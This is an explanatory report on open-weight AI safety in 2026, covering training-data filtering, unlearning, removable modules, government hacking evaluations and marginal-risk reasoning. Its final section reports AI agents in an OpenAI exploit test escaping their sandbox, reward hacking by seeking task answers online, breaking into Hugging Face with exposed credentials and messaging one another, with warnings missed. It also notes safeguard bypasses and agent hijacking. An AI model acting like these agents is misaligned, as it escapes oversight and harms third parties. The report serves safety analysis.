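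Other attempts have gone less well. OpenAI researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. In the results so far, Casper and colleagues see that filtering tends to work when the developer removes an entire field of science or engineering, but works poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. A model may be able to work out a narrow topic from the surrounding science, though researchers do not yet know how often this happens. The attempts are also hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much they removed.

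Filtering a full-sized training set is also hard. The text comes in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, so a filter that works for a small model could let too much harmful text through for a large one. The developer may discover that the filter is faulty only at the end of a long, expensive training run.

Users can also put the knowledge back. A filtered model can use the missing documents if someone supplies them or connects it to a search tool that finds them. Someone with enough material can also train the model on it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at most make this burdensome.

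In both cases, however, the user must already have the dangerous material or be able to find and recognise it. Filtering therefore probably protects best against novices, who would rely on the model for the knowledge itself. It would do much less against a state laboratory with its own experts and archives.

### Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced that it had removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the leading open-weight model. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026).

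Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general programming material. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, and counted a task as solved if the model produced a working attack within three attempts.

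*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. By these figures, the new training added 57.2 percentage points and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Most of the gain came from training that Moonshot kept, presumably in general programming, since a model that can write and debug complicated software has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

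This is not a fair test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*, which filters data from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the cuts apparently did not affect K3's initial training. Filtering from the beginning might have achieved more. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it largely on Claude's answers, and Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking questions. If so, missing data did limit K3's hacking ability, but further training on other material then made up much of the difference.

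Moonshot compared its model with the best closed ones and found that it was still behind models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's own tests put K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. The two still don't carry equal risk, because a closed model's provider can monitor its users and ban them. Moonshot could reply that anyone who wanted an open-weight model good at hacking already had one. By its own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scores 85.7% on the same test. If so, the cuts gave the public little extra protection, but releasing K3.1 Pro also added less risk than one would expect from its score.

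Moonshot had reasons besides safety to announce the cuts. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for finding software flaws, and in July the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. Still, developers seldom publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safety measure, and similar comparisons from other developers would also be useful.

### Training a model to resist tampering

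Filtering requires a developer to decide what is dangerous before training begins. Several research groups have looked for ways to protect a model that already has dangerous knowledge. Tamper-resistant training is meant to embed safeguards so deeply that removing them would take an effort closer to retraining the model than to briefly fine-tuning it. According to Tse and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues consider this work promising but hard to make robust.

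One difficulty is that people alter weights in many ways, often routine ones. Users quantize models or merge two to combine their strengths, and Tse and colleagues list both among the changes a safeguard has to withstand. They report that current safeguards typically fail against at least some of the changes on their list. A defence also has to allow legitimate changes, because blocking all further training would remove one of the main reasons for wanting the weights.

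A related approach, machine unlearning, trains a finished model to forget selected knowledge. So far it seems to hide knowledge more than erase it. Researchers cited by Tse and colleagues undid the effects of leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject. Even a model that had really forgotten something could learn it again from the text of a request, a weakness that filtering shares.

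Tse and colleagues warn that common tests of these defences can make them look more durable than they are. A developer who relied on such a test would discover the weakness too late, after the weights were public. Özcan and colleagues, who work at a European research centre, acknowledge that the defences either weaken useful abilities or fail against determined users, but they think it is far too early to dismiss them and want developers to spend more on them. That is a reasonable case for research, but it does not help a developer who has to decide this month whether to publish a dangerous model.

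Some researchers propose encrypting the weights, so that a model runs only after an authorised party unlocks it. Nobody has demonstrated this on a model near the frontier. Encryption would also let the developer regain some control over who uses the model, so users would lose part of the independence that advocates of open weights value.

### Removable modules

Knowledge of viruses helps people make vaccines as well as weapons, so filtering it out also hurts legitimate users. A developer could train one model with virology for vetted researchers and one without it for everyone else, but each would need its own expensive training run. Researchers mainly from Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio describe a way to get both models from a single run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026).

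Their method, GRAM, collects sensitive knowledge in separate parts of the model that the developer can later remove. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, GRAM adds a few small modules beside a large core, with one module for each sensitive subject. For the four subjects in their main experiment, which included the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialised code, the calculation in a layer is

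*output = core(x) + v · virology(x) + c · cybersecurity(x) + n · nuclear physics(x) + l · Lisp(x)*

Here *x* is the layer's input, and *v*, *c*, *n* and *l* are each 1 if the corresponding module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, a label on each text determines which parts of the model learn from it. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module are both on. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only half the time, so knowledge specific to virology tends to collect in the module. General text always adjusts the core. Training also switches on a random module for a fifth of the general batches, which trains the core to work with or without one. To produce a version without virology, the developer sets *v* to 0. The developer could also delete the module from the file before an open release.

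Roland and colleagues measure what remains with a "compute ratio":

*compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the subject's text equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training*

If an ordinary model trains for 100 days, and GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as that model did on day 60, the ratio is 60/100, or 0.6. Developers want the ratio to be near 1 for subjects the model should keep and as low as possible for subjects it should lose. It rarely gets close to zero, because a model trained on English can predict much of any English text.

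A first experiment used children's stories on 48 topics, four of which were treated as sensitive. On the topics meant to be kept, GRAM scored 0.95 and separately trained, filtered models scored 0.96. On one topic meant to be removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of the four subjects in the formula. GRAM again came close to filtering and used a fifth of the training compute, because filtering required training five separate models.

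They also tried to reteach the models the removed subjects, using about half a million tokens of text. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while the same retraining mostly reversed an unlearning method they tested for comparison. They expect that someone with much more text or computing power would recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, its ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues think that once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This could matter a lot in practice, because no developer can label trillions of words without mistakes.

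The removal also became more thorough as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 560 times as many as the largest model in the study. Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and the biggest gave an odd result on the subject it was supposed to keep, which they attribute to its settings. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models could help someone cause harm. They also did not test what happens when a developer trains the finished model to follow instructions, which might mix the subjects together again.

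*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses that last problem with a mixture of experts, the design that GLM-5.2 uses. A component called a router sends each token to a few "experts", which are separate groups of weights. The method collects hazardous knowledge in certain experts and keeps sending related text to them in later stages of training, so that new hazardous knowledge ends up there too. The developer then removes those experts from the public version and keeps the full version for authorised users. The developer would have to guard the full version well, because a thief could publish it.

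Amodei mentions the AE Studio work as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to be interested, since the technique would let a company with closed models offer sensitive abilities only to vetted customers. For open releases, its main limit is probably that dangerous and useful abilities can depend on the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to separate them in that case. Moonshot's results suggest that hacking and programming overlap in this way. Removable modules and filtering may therefore be more useful against biological misuse than against cyberattacks, which caused most of the alarm in 2026.

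### What outsiders can do with the weights

The July letter's signatories reply that publishing weights makes safeguards easier to develop, because many more people can examine the model. Amodei thinks publishing weights is at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Some safety research needs the weights, however.

The clearest example is interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Researchers also need weights to find out how bad a model could become in the wrong hands. Tse and colleagues explain that altering the weights gives a better estimate of the most a model can do than sending it requests, which shows only the least it can do. This kind of work produced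 the finding that unlearning often hides knowledge.

Outsiders do not always need a public release to study a model. A developer can give the weights to selected researchers under agreed conditions, or let auditors examine the model before its release. Tse and colleagues think such arrangements preserve many of the benefits of openness. But the developer would choose who studies its model, and might leave out likely critics. A public release also reaches people at small institutions whom no company would think to invite.

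Research on a released model mostly benefits later models. If researchers find a dangerous flaw, the developer can avoid it in later models, but people who want to exploit it can keep the old copy. The argument for openness is therefore stronger when the model is too weak to do serious damage, although some problems may appear only in strong models.

Building the most durable safeguards takes more than published weights. *Deep Ignorance* and GRAM trained their own models from scratch because they had to control what went into them. This took data and computing power, which another company's finished model could not have replaced. Casper and colleagues therefore ask developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. A developer that disclosed what it filtered out and how well the filtering worked would help others build safer models, whether or not it published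 its own.

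## How much harm can today's open-weight models do?

The loss of safeguards matters only if a model can do something dangerous without them. In 2026 British and American government testers, along with several companies and research groups, measured this mainly for hacking. There is much less public evidence about biology, or about harm that has already happened. The tests measure ability under controlled conditions, but the damage a model does in practice also depends on who uses it, how well the victims defend themselves, and what those users could have done without it.

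### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, the idea NTIA adopted in 2024, takes account of that last point. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explained how to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In its simplest form:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it*

Some risk exists even if a model is not released, because criminals already have search engines, ordinary hacking tools, older open-weight models and closed models whose safeguards they sometimes get past. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask anyone who warns of a danger to describe a specific threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, and only then show what the release adds. They found that the research available at the time was not good enough to do this for most kinds of misuse.

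As an invented example, suppose 1,000 criminal groups try to break into hospitals in a year, and 2% succeed with the tools they have, for a total of 20 break-ins. If a new open-weight model raises the success rate to 3%, there will be 30, and the marginal risk is the extra 10 break-ins. But if an equally good open-weight model was already available, the groups were probably succeeding 3% of the time anyway, and the new release adds almost nothing. In a real calculation, tests can help estimate only how much more a criminal could do with the new model than with the old ones.

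A new open-weight model's test result is therefore most useful when compared with those of the best earlier open-weight model and of closed models. The first comparison shows what the release adds for someone who wants to work without supervision. The second shows how much that person could gain by getting past a provider's safeguards instead.

### AISI's test of two Chinese models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, was the institute's first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, and identified which closed models had performed equally well.

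The first part consisted of 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a software flaw, attacking a website or breaking a code. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person who knew little about security, 25 for someone with one to three years of experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

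The second part, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the stronger Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

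AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured 6 to 10 months. The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use:

| What AISI ran | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed price ÷ open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
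| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ. Low prices matter most to criminals who attack many targets and need only a few successes. For them, a weaker model at $1.19 a run could be more useful than a better one at $85.

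The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended company's because it had no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI gives the network results less weight than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

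On the other hand, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, as a determined attacker might. AISI also warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

### American tests of the same model

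The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model hacked about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

CAISI combined several tests into one scale with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. It can compare models even if they did not all take the same tests. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

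*odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)*

If model B solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model that is 200 points better solves it 76% of the time (about 3.2 to 1), and one that is 400 points better solves it 91% of the time (10 to 1). CAISI can express a gap in months by looking up when the best closed models had the open-weight model's current score.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, also appears in most of the later reports. It measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, or exploit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs inside web pages. For each flaw, a model can reach up to 16 milestones, from causing a crash to taking control of the program, and its score is the share of milestones it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2%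 for Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 285 hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, while the three closed models scored between 48% and 71%.

GLM-5.2 was clearly worse at hacking than the closed models, but to measure those models' full ability, CAISI had switched off filters that ordinary customers could not. In a separate check of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which do not state a criminal purpose. CAISI regards such figures as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs it can remove the refusals.

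CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which endangers the model's own users. An attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an agent reading it obeys them. None of the 31 publicly known attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. It also resisted newly developed attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

### Kimi K3 and the one success in ten

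UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was better than GLM-5.2 and far behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, so differences of two or three points between reports probably mean little.

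Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's 32% came entirely from less serious milestones. By this measure, its release did not give criminals a tool for taking over an up-to-date browser.

Kimi K3's results on the simulated company network were more worrying. On average, it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

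An attacker who can try repeatedly cares more about the occasional success than about the average. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

*chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give 90%. The 10% is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of less than 1% or more than 40%. The formula also holds only if attempts are independent, but a failed attack on a real company may alert its staff. Repeated attempts would therefore help an attacker more against many small victims than against a single large one.

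### GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview

In August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of its capabilities.

GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, according to Zhipu's own figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, about a point more than two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%) and Mythos 5 (83.8%). But it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test of building attacks, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

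The table puts the ExploitBench scores together. Different organisations ran the test with different settings, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

| Model | Access | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight, June | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight, July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
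| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight, August | 54.4% | Zhipu |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, selected users only | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Zhipu |

If Zhipu's figure is right, the best open-weight score rose by about 22 points in a month and came close to the score of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), compared with 56 (about 14%) for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, but never got past those of the Claude models they tested. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly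 increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells closed models partly on their safeguards, so these findings suit its business. The finding about GLM-5.3's ability has plenty of independent support. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI judged it the best open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. The security company Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in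 controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which could make it less dependable for criminals as well as for honest users.

The finding about Claude's safeguards relies more on Anthropic's own claims. The bypass rates for GLM-5.3 matter mainly when people use the model through a host and cannot alter its weights.

The most concrete demonstration is *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, which tested GLM-5.3 on six recent releases of the Firefox browser. The model compromised all six for about $1,000 in computing. A victim would only have had to open a web page for an attacker to read files on their computer and steal saved passwords. Mozilla had already repaired the flaws, which made the task easier than finding unknown ones, but the repairs had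 not yet reached users. The test still shows that the model can do serious damage to current software as widely used as Firefox, which has about 200 million users.

GLM-5.3 was much more useful than Kimi K3 to anyone who wanted to build exploits without supervision. It was weaker than the best closed models, but no provider could close the user's account. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may have exceeded the threat, citing Kimi K3's weak results. GLM-5.3 scored much higher than Kimi K3 on the same test, which weakens that argument.

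### How large the gap was in December

Estimates of the capability gap range from three to ten months, mostly because they measure different things. Raschka and Epoch AI each use a general index, and Epoch AI averages the gap since January 2026. Mozilla measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate for GLM-5.3 that can be compared with AISI's estimates for earlier models.

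| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

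The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate open-weight models' abilities. A developer may tune a model for a well-known test, or the answers may be in its training data. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On a well-known public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Mythos Preview scored 89.6%. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. However, the private test may simply be harder, and hard tests separate strong models better.

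The gap isn't closing steadily, either. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, and Amazon's Ergo, in December, was 175.

Figures from Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, suggest that open-weight models are catching up faster. In its data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, while the length that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. At the closed models' rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5). If both rates continued, open-weight models would draw level in about eleven months, but a small change in either rate would change that estimate considerably.

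The latest evidence on hacking is AISI's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. The model matched Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, so the gap was about five months. That is within the range AISI gave in July.

In those months, open-weight models' abilities changed far more than the gap did. In June, the best open-weight model stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack. By November, the best one was comparable to a closed model that was better than Mythos Preview at building exploits. The gap is the time defenders have to prepare, but a five-month gap in late 2026 gives the public much more dangerous abilities than the same gap did a year earlier.

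### Biology

Evidence about biological weapons needs separate treatment. The possible harm is greater because nobody can recall a virus once it is released, whereas a software company can repair a flaw after an attack. The tests are also weaker, because making a virus takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a model cannot supply, and because there are no recorded attacks to check the tests against.

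The best-known early test came in August 2025, when OpenAI researchers trained copies of gpt-oss for misuse before releasing it. They trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, to learn the worst that someone else could do with the weights. Both copies still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its threshold for high risk in both fields. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models of the time, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI took these results as a reason to publish the weights.

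The method was sound because it measured what a determined person could extract from a model and compared that with what was already available. But OpenAI was testing its own product, the result applies to models from mid-2025, and the baseline is long out of date.

CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2 and found that it answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American closed ones, and in more detail than the American models did. Well-known tricks for getting past its refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct, so the assessment provides little evidence of whether the model's help would have been useful.

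General science tests provide indirect evidence. On GPQA, which includes biology questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On a set of harder problems, including olympiad questions, they scored 74.5% and 83.0%. The two models differ much less in scientific knowledge than in their ability to build exploits.

Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matches the overall ability of a closed model from December 2025. It has therefore probably reached the level at which those companies could no longer rule out the danger, although this does not prove that the danger exists. The joint test of Kimi K3 and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 covered only hacking, so they do not help settle whether open-weight models can give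 novices this help. A repeat of OpenAI's experiment on a current Chinese model, by a tester with no product to sell, would be much more informative.

### From ability to damage

Test scores can exaggerate the danger of a model if attackers cannot use it as well as testers can. Nathan Lambert made this argument after Mythos was announced. According to 4o4-ai's summary, he objected to the assumption that anyone who downloads a model can use it just as effectively in the real world without the necessary computing power and tools. He also thought critics were wrong to treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed.

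He is right that a file of weights is not a working hacking operation, but the cost of one is modest for an organised criminal group. The Firefox attacks took about $1,000 of computing. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights need 160 GB and could fit on two of the 141 GB chips in vLLM's guide. The tools are probably a greater obstacle for novices, at least until someone shares them in a convenient package.

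Test scores can also understate the danger, because most crime does not depend on brilliant exploits. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes a criminal economy of people who sell access to hacked networks, move money and trade attack software. Saxe argues that no single task holds most of this economy back, but that a private agent helping with many tasks could transform it. One person could supervise several agents as they break into networks and extend their access. Anthropic has documented criminals and spies working this way with Claude, where the company could detect them, but no provider would be able to if they ran a model on their own server.

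If Saxe is right, the marginal risk of open-weight models began to rise before GLM-5.3, and ExploitBench is not the best way to measure it. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast. The added harm would take the form of more ordinary attacks, which are hard to attribute to any one model.

### Harm that has already happened

The best-documented harm from open weights is the synthetic child sexual abuse material that Casper and colleagues describe. People make it with altered image models far less capable than GLM-5.3. Even a weak model is enough because these users need little skill and, unlike hackers, do not have to defeat anyone's defences.

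Documented cyberattacks are rarer and less clear. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported malicious software that used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, to write commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. This was misuse of an open-weight model, but the marginal risk was probably small. The commands did simple things, such as collecting documents, that any competent hacker could have programmed. The software also reached the model through a hosted service at Hugging Face, and the host could have blocked its access.

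A month later, the security company ESET reported finding ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that used OpenAI's gpt-oss. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and nobody had used it in an attack.

The most serious recent case is an attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported in August that Dream, a cybersecurity company, had found that "open-source AI agents" played a part in it. That phrase may refer only to the software around the model, which can be open-source even when the model is closed. The case shows that attackers use AI agents against governments, but it is weaker evidence that they needed open weights to do so.

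Security researchers discussed criminal interest in GLM-5.2 when it came out. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), they expected it to make advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible, but the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were not yet very good.

In October Lambert returned to the subject in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, writing that little serious harm had been publicly traced to GLM-5.3 despite the warnings about it. Lambert builds open models and has argued for them for years, but on the public record he seems to be right. This is evidence against predictions that the release would immediately lead to a wave of disasters.

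It is weaker evidence against a more moderate prediction. When Lambert wrote, the weights had been public for less than ten weeks, and serious attacks can take months to prepare and discover. Victims seldom learn which model an attacker used, and nobody can monitor a private copy. The more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for only a month by early December. Still, critics cannot count undiscovered attacks as evidence. If open-weight models were already making serious attacks much easier, companies and insurers should eventually see more successful break-ins, even if they could not tell whether an attacker had used a downloaded model or a hosted one.

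## What went wrong with closed, hosted models?

Closed models were behind a series of break-ins in 2025 and 2026. These break-ins are better documented than attacks with open-weight models, partly because the developers could search their own logs.

The incidents had different causes. Some agents broke into outside systems while their own developer was testing or using them. Criminals and spies used a publicly available AI service to attack others. In June 2026, a government order cut off customers' access to two models that were working normally.

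### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of the production infrastructure that runs its public service. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, leaving more than 17,000 events in the logs. The company did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was open-weight or closed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

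OpenAI later published a technical report on the breach. Its staff had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers to find the limit of the models' abilities. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. Most of the activity came from an experimental model, never intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with its safeguards on, played a smaller part.

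The agents got out through flaws in supporting software that its maker did not know about, and from 8 July they could reach public websites. Several inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and, from 11 to 13 July, used them along with flaws in the company's own systems to break in. Agents on separate tasks left messages for one another about what they had found. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running commands on a Hugging Face server.

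The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging, and misused a customer's account at one other company and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It used GLM-5.2 for the investigation because hosted models had blocked the work.

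#### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing it as intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (0.93 ÷ 198, compared with 0.07 ÷ 700). The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join in.

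Training had encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the copy. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during the training that led to the experimental model.

#### The warnings OpenAI missed

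OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. On 26 May agents in training reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet the next day.

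The company then took a week to connect its agents with the break-in. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, following another alert, it found suspicious activity on its own systems, where agents had gained administrator control of part of the research infrastructure. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. By then Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and told the public.

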